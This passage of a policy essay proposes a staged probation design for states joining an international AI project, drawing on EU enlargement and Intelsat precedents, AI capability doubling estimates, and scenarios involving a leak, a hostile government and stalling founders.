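The EU did better when an outsider could check the fault, as with Bulgarian aviation and Croatia's arrest-warrant law, than with the CVM's vaguer benchmarks. Many promises to an AI project would be easy enough to check. Inspectors could check whether guards control a building, whether an agency vets its staff, and whether national law bans large training runs outside the project.

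Theft is much harder to detect, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The project may not notice for years, and it may be able to tell from its records who opened a document but not whether a government asked for it.

The best reply is to inspect a state's precautions before anything goes wrong, as European inspectors did with Bulgarian aviation. For example, an AI project could hire a team to try to steal a harmless marked file. If the team succeeded, the state would fail the test, even if no spy had yet used the same weakness. Such tests make leaks less likely but cannot rule them out.

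The founders would therefore have to limit what a new member could access. They could not take back knowledge or copied weights, so the third premise fails for the rights that matter most to security. The founders would have to withhold those rights during probation.

### Who would judge

The Commission can investigate a new member, and the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission. A new AI project would have no equivalent of either. Its founders would need to agree on a charter, hire inspectors whom every member would let into its secure buildings, and find judges who understood the technology.

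Not every government trusts the Commission. According to Antena 3's *Prima țară care ar putea fi supusă unei perioade de probă*, the text on Montenegro that ambassadors discussed in October 2026 would give governments two weeks to reject or amend a Commission proposal to use the new safeguard, and the new member at least two weeks to comment. The governments that objected to giving the Commission so much power would be unlikely to give more to a body with no record.

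However, an AI project could give its judge a narrower job. The EU asks someone to decide whether a country's courts are independent and whether its ministers cooperate sincerely. An AI project could instead have a small panel of arbitrators apply a written list of security rules. Forethought's draft treaty already leaves one major question, whether AGI has arrived, to an expert committee if necessary.

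No panel could force a powerful founder to obey. Forethought proposes shutdown switches in case the United States tries to seize the data centres, so it evidently does not expect a treaty to be enough, and a small entrant would have no such switch.

### Whether the existing members keep their promises

A promotion that needs every member's consent can stall for years, as Bulgaria and Romania found with Schengen. The European Parliament has acknowledged that unanimity at intermediate stages of enlargement protects each member's concerns but may slow the process. The European Commission (2026) expects unanimity to become even harder to reach in a larger Union. If every full member of an AI project had to approve each promotion, each promoted state would gain a veto over later promotions.

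Intelsat gives some reason for optimism. Its 1964 agreements were temporary and obliged the United States to call talks on permanent ones. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. These agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. The United States had expected its influence to shrink and had accepted this so that the system could start quickly.

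But a government that thinks AI will decide which country is strongest has a better reason to break its word than the United States had over satellites. The renegotiation also took four years, which is a long time in AI.

### Seven years and twenty-one doublings

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that this length has doubled every 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven.

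The table applies both of Anthropic's figures to some of the EU's periods. It is arithmetic, not a forecast.

| EU period | Length | Doublings at four months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia's dispute over the arrest warrant | 3 months | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Restrictions on Bulgarian airlines | 20 months | 5 | about 3 |
| Window for the safeguard clauses since 2003 | 3 years | 9 | about 5 |
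| Longest limits on workers | 7 years | 21 | 12 |
| Probation in the draft for Montenegro, without the extension | 10 years | 30 | about 17 |

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, managed twelve-hour tasks. Twenty-one doublings would turn twelve hours into 25 million, or more than 12,000 years of one person's work. This figure is only illustrative. AISI cautions that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and Anthropic accepts that progress could flatten, for example if chips or electricity ran short, though it thinks this unlikely.

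Nobody can check the trend very far, either. METR, a research organisation, ran the tests that supply most of these figures, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A single doubling from twelve hours goes past that limit. METR (2026) also thinks that errors in estimating how long people take may inflate the results for the best models. Its very rough correction is to cut those results by 30%, which is about half a doubling, or two months at the faster rate, but it cannot rule out any cut from zero to 60%. The rate is also uncertain. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and if the doubling time were eight months, seven years would contain ten or eleven doublings.

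Even the slowest of these rates is a problem for a seven-year trial. Rules drafted when a state joined would refer to models that nobody used by the time the state was promoted. The founders could partly avoid this by defining a newcomer's rights relative to everyone else's, as the Act of Accession did with farm payments.

A right to use the project's models can also become worthless if access is delayed too long. Epoch AI, which measures progress across many tests, found in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If the project let a probationary member use only year-old models, the member would be better off downloading one for free. Even a four-month delay may be too long in some fields, since a government defending its networks would want the model its attackers were using.

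The four-month gap is an average over many abilities, and in October Epoch AI put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. The gap could also widen a great deal if the project stopped other large training runs, as both Forethought and Hausenloy and colleagues intend. A project four months ahead has little to withhold from newcomers and not much to lose from a leak, while one three years ahead could ask a great deal of them, but a single leak could be a disaster.

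A government's reliability takes years to judge, because it depends on elections, courts and habits in the civil service. AI improves far too fast for a trial that long. The founders would therefore have to give up the idea that probation will reveal a state's future conduct. They could instead use a short trial to check its security, and keep a power to act against any member for as long as the project exists.

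### A design with three stages

One design along these lines would take a state from entry to full rights in about two years.

| | Stage 1, from entry | Stage 2, after 12 months | Stage 3, after 12 more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Current models through the controlled service | Same | Same |
| Computing time | Small training runs | Larger runs, each with permission | Same terms as other members |
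| Posts for researchers | Applied and published work | Some restricted research | All research, including the largest models |
| Security information | Warnings about dangerous faults | Also the defences of any site the state hosts | Same terms as other members |
| Vote | Budget and research priorities | Also admissions and ordinary rules | Also deploying models and releasing weights |
| Test for promotion | Its laws ban secret training runs; its agencies pass an inspection and a staged theft | It passes an unannounced inspection and has reported every known incident | None |

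The most dangerous right would be holding a complete copy of the weights, and no state would have it during probation or afterwards. A newcomer would use the same models as full members from the first day, because access only to older models would give it little reason to join.

Germany, France and the Benelux states have suggested varying new members' voting rights by subject in the EU as well. Their paper, quoted in Alfapress' *EU prepares for enlargement, analysis by REL*, asks for a discussion of temporary limits on new members' votes, especially where unanimity applies, as in enlargement, foreign policy and the long-term budget. They separate subjects by voting rule, while the table separates them by whether the members can reverse a decision later.

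Inspectors would carry out the tests, and a panel of five would settle disputes. The existing members would choose two panelists, the newcomer would choose two, and those four would choose the fifth, who would chair the panel. None of the five could work for a member government. The newcomer's voting record would not count in either test.

After a favourable inspection, a majority of the existing members could delay promotion for up to three months without explaining why. To delay it longer, they would have to name the test the state had failed, and the panel would have one month to accept or reject their reasons. If it rejected them, promotion would be automatic. A state that passed both tests at the first attempt would therefore have full rights within 32 months.

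Suspension would be narrow and would work as follows:

- Security staff could cut off the access involved in a breach at once, for no more than fourteen days.
- Only the panel could extend this, after hearing the state, and only for the right that the state or its citizens had misused.
- A state that hid a breach or refused an inspection would lose all its posts and its vote on deploying models and releasing weights. If it was still on trial, it would also start its current stage again.
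- Inspectors would have to return within thirty days of a claim that the state had fixed the fault. If they agreed, it would get its rights back automatically.

These rules would apply to every member for as long as the project lasted. The founders of a new project could agree to them before anyone had a veto to defend. The United States might not accept a panel that could suspend its vote, in which case the founders could openly exempt the largest investor. That would be unequal, but most members would still be under the same rules.

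### A leak in month five

Suppose a country joins a project of ten members in January 2030. In May the project learns from its records that one of the country's engineers copied several hundred pages on making models cheaper to run and sent them to a company at home.

Security staff close the engineer's account that day and block the other researchers in his group who are from the same country. The two-week procedure drafted for Montenegro would have been far too slow. The country's government reports what it knows within two days and arrests him. The panel hears the government's account and keeps the block on that one research group until inspectors are satisfied with the country's vetting. The country's hospitals continue to use the service, and its government still votes on the budget.

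The stages have limited the damage, since an engineer doing applied work could not reach the methods behind the largest models, but the company still has the stolen pages. If the government had hidden the theft, all its researchers would have lost their posts and its twelve months would have started again.

The design has a weakness that better drafting would not fix. The panel can establish whether a government reported a theft promptly, but perhaps not whether the government ordered it. A government that sent the engineer, received the pages and then had him arrested would pass. The project might also not discover the copying until 2033, when the country would already have full rights.

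### A change of government in year four

The same country passes its tests and reaches the third stage in 2032. In spring 2033 it elects a government hostile to the founders. A three-year probation would have ended a few months earlier, but the suspension rules still apply because they have no end date.

The new government starts by voting against the founders on everything. The project takes no action, because voting no is not a breach and a hostile member without a veto rarely changes the outcome with one vote among eleven.

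It then fills the courts with loyalists. The EU's proposed safeguard is meant for such cases, but the design provides no response unless the change in the courts affects the project's security, for example because prosecutors stop pursuing leaks. Some founders would find that intolerable, especially if the police were using the project's models to watch the opposition. The terms of service could forbid such surveillance, and the project could cut off the police if it found such use in its records. But the project could not restore the judges, and the EU has mostly been unable to do so either.

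In autumn the government bars inspectors from a data centre. The case is easy to judge because the inspectors were either let in or turned away. The panel hears the government, then suspends the member's posts and its vote on deploying models and releasing weights. But the country's researchers have already spent more than a year working on the largest models, and they keep what they learned. A longer trial would have delayed that access without making the election any more predictable. Founders who could not accept this risk would have to withhold their most sensitive methods from later members permanently, and tell those members before they joined.

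### Members who stall

Now suppose the country has had no leak and passes its first inspection in January 2031. One founder has a trade dispute with it and persuades five others to delay its promotion. The six don't have to give a reason until April, when they cite a lack of mutual trust, which is not one of the tests. The panel rejects this reason in May, and the country moves to the second stage four months late. Under the Schengen rule, the founder with the trade dispute could have blocked the promotion alone and indefinitely.

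The six could also stall by raising the standard or keeping the inspectors away. To prevent the first, the treaty should fix the tests at entry and allow stricter ones only if they bind every member. A deadline for the inspection would help with the second, but if the country passed by default when nobody came, the project would be promoting a state whose security nobody had checked. That risk may be acceptable for the early rights, which the project can withdraw, but probably not for the largest models.

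Open defiance by a founder would be the hardest problem to deal with. The panel could tell the project's staff to count the entrant's vote, but it could not make a founder unlock a laboratory on its own territory. The entrant would therefore need something to withhold in response. If it owed the project €300 million, it might pay €100 million on entry and the rest in two parts, one at each promotion. Withholding a payment would put pressure on a project that needed cash for its next training run, but it might not sway the richest founder.

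Intelsat's most important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement, so the Europeans could slow these decisions but not block them for ever. An AI project could make stalling harder in a similar way, by requiring a majority of six members to keep a qualified state waiting during the first three months and eight after that.
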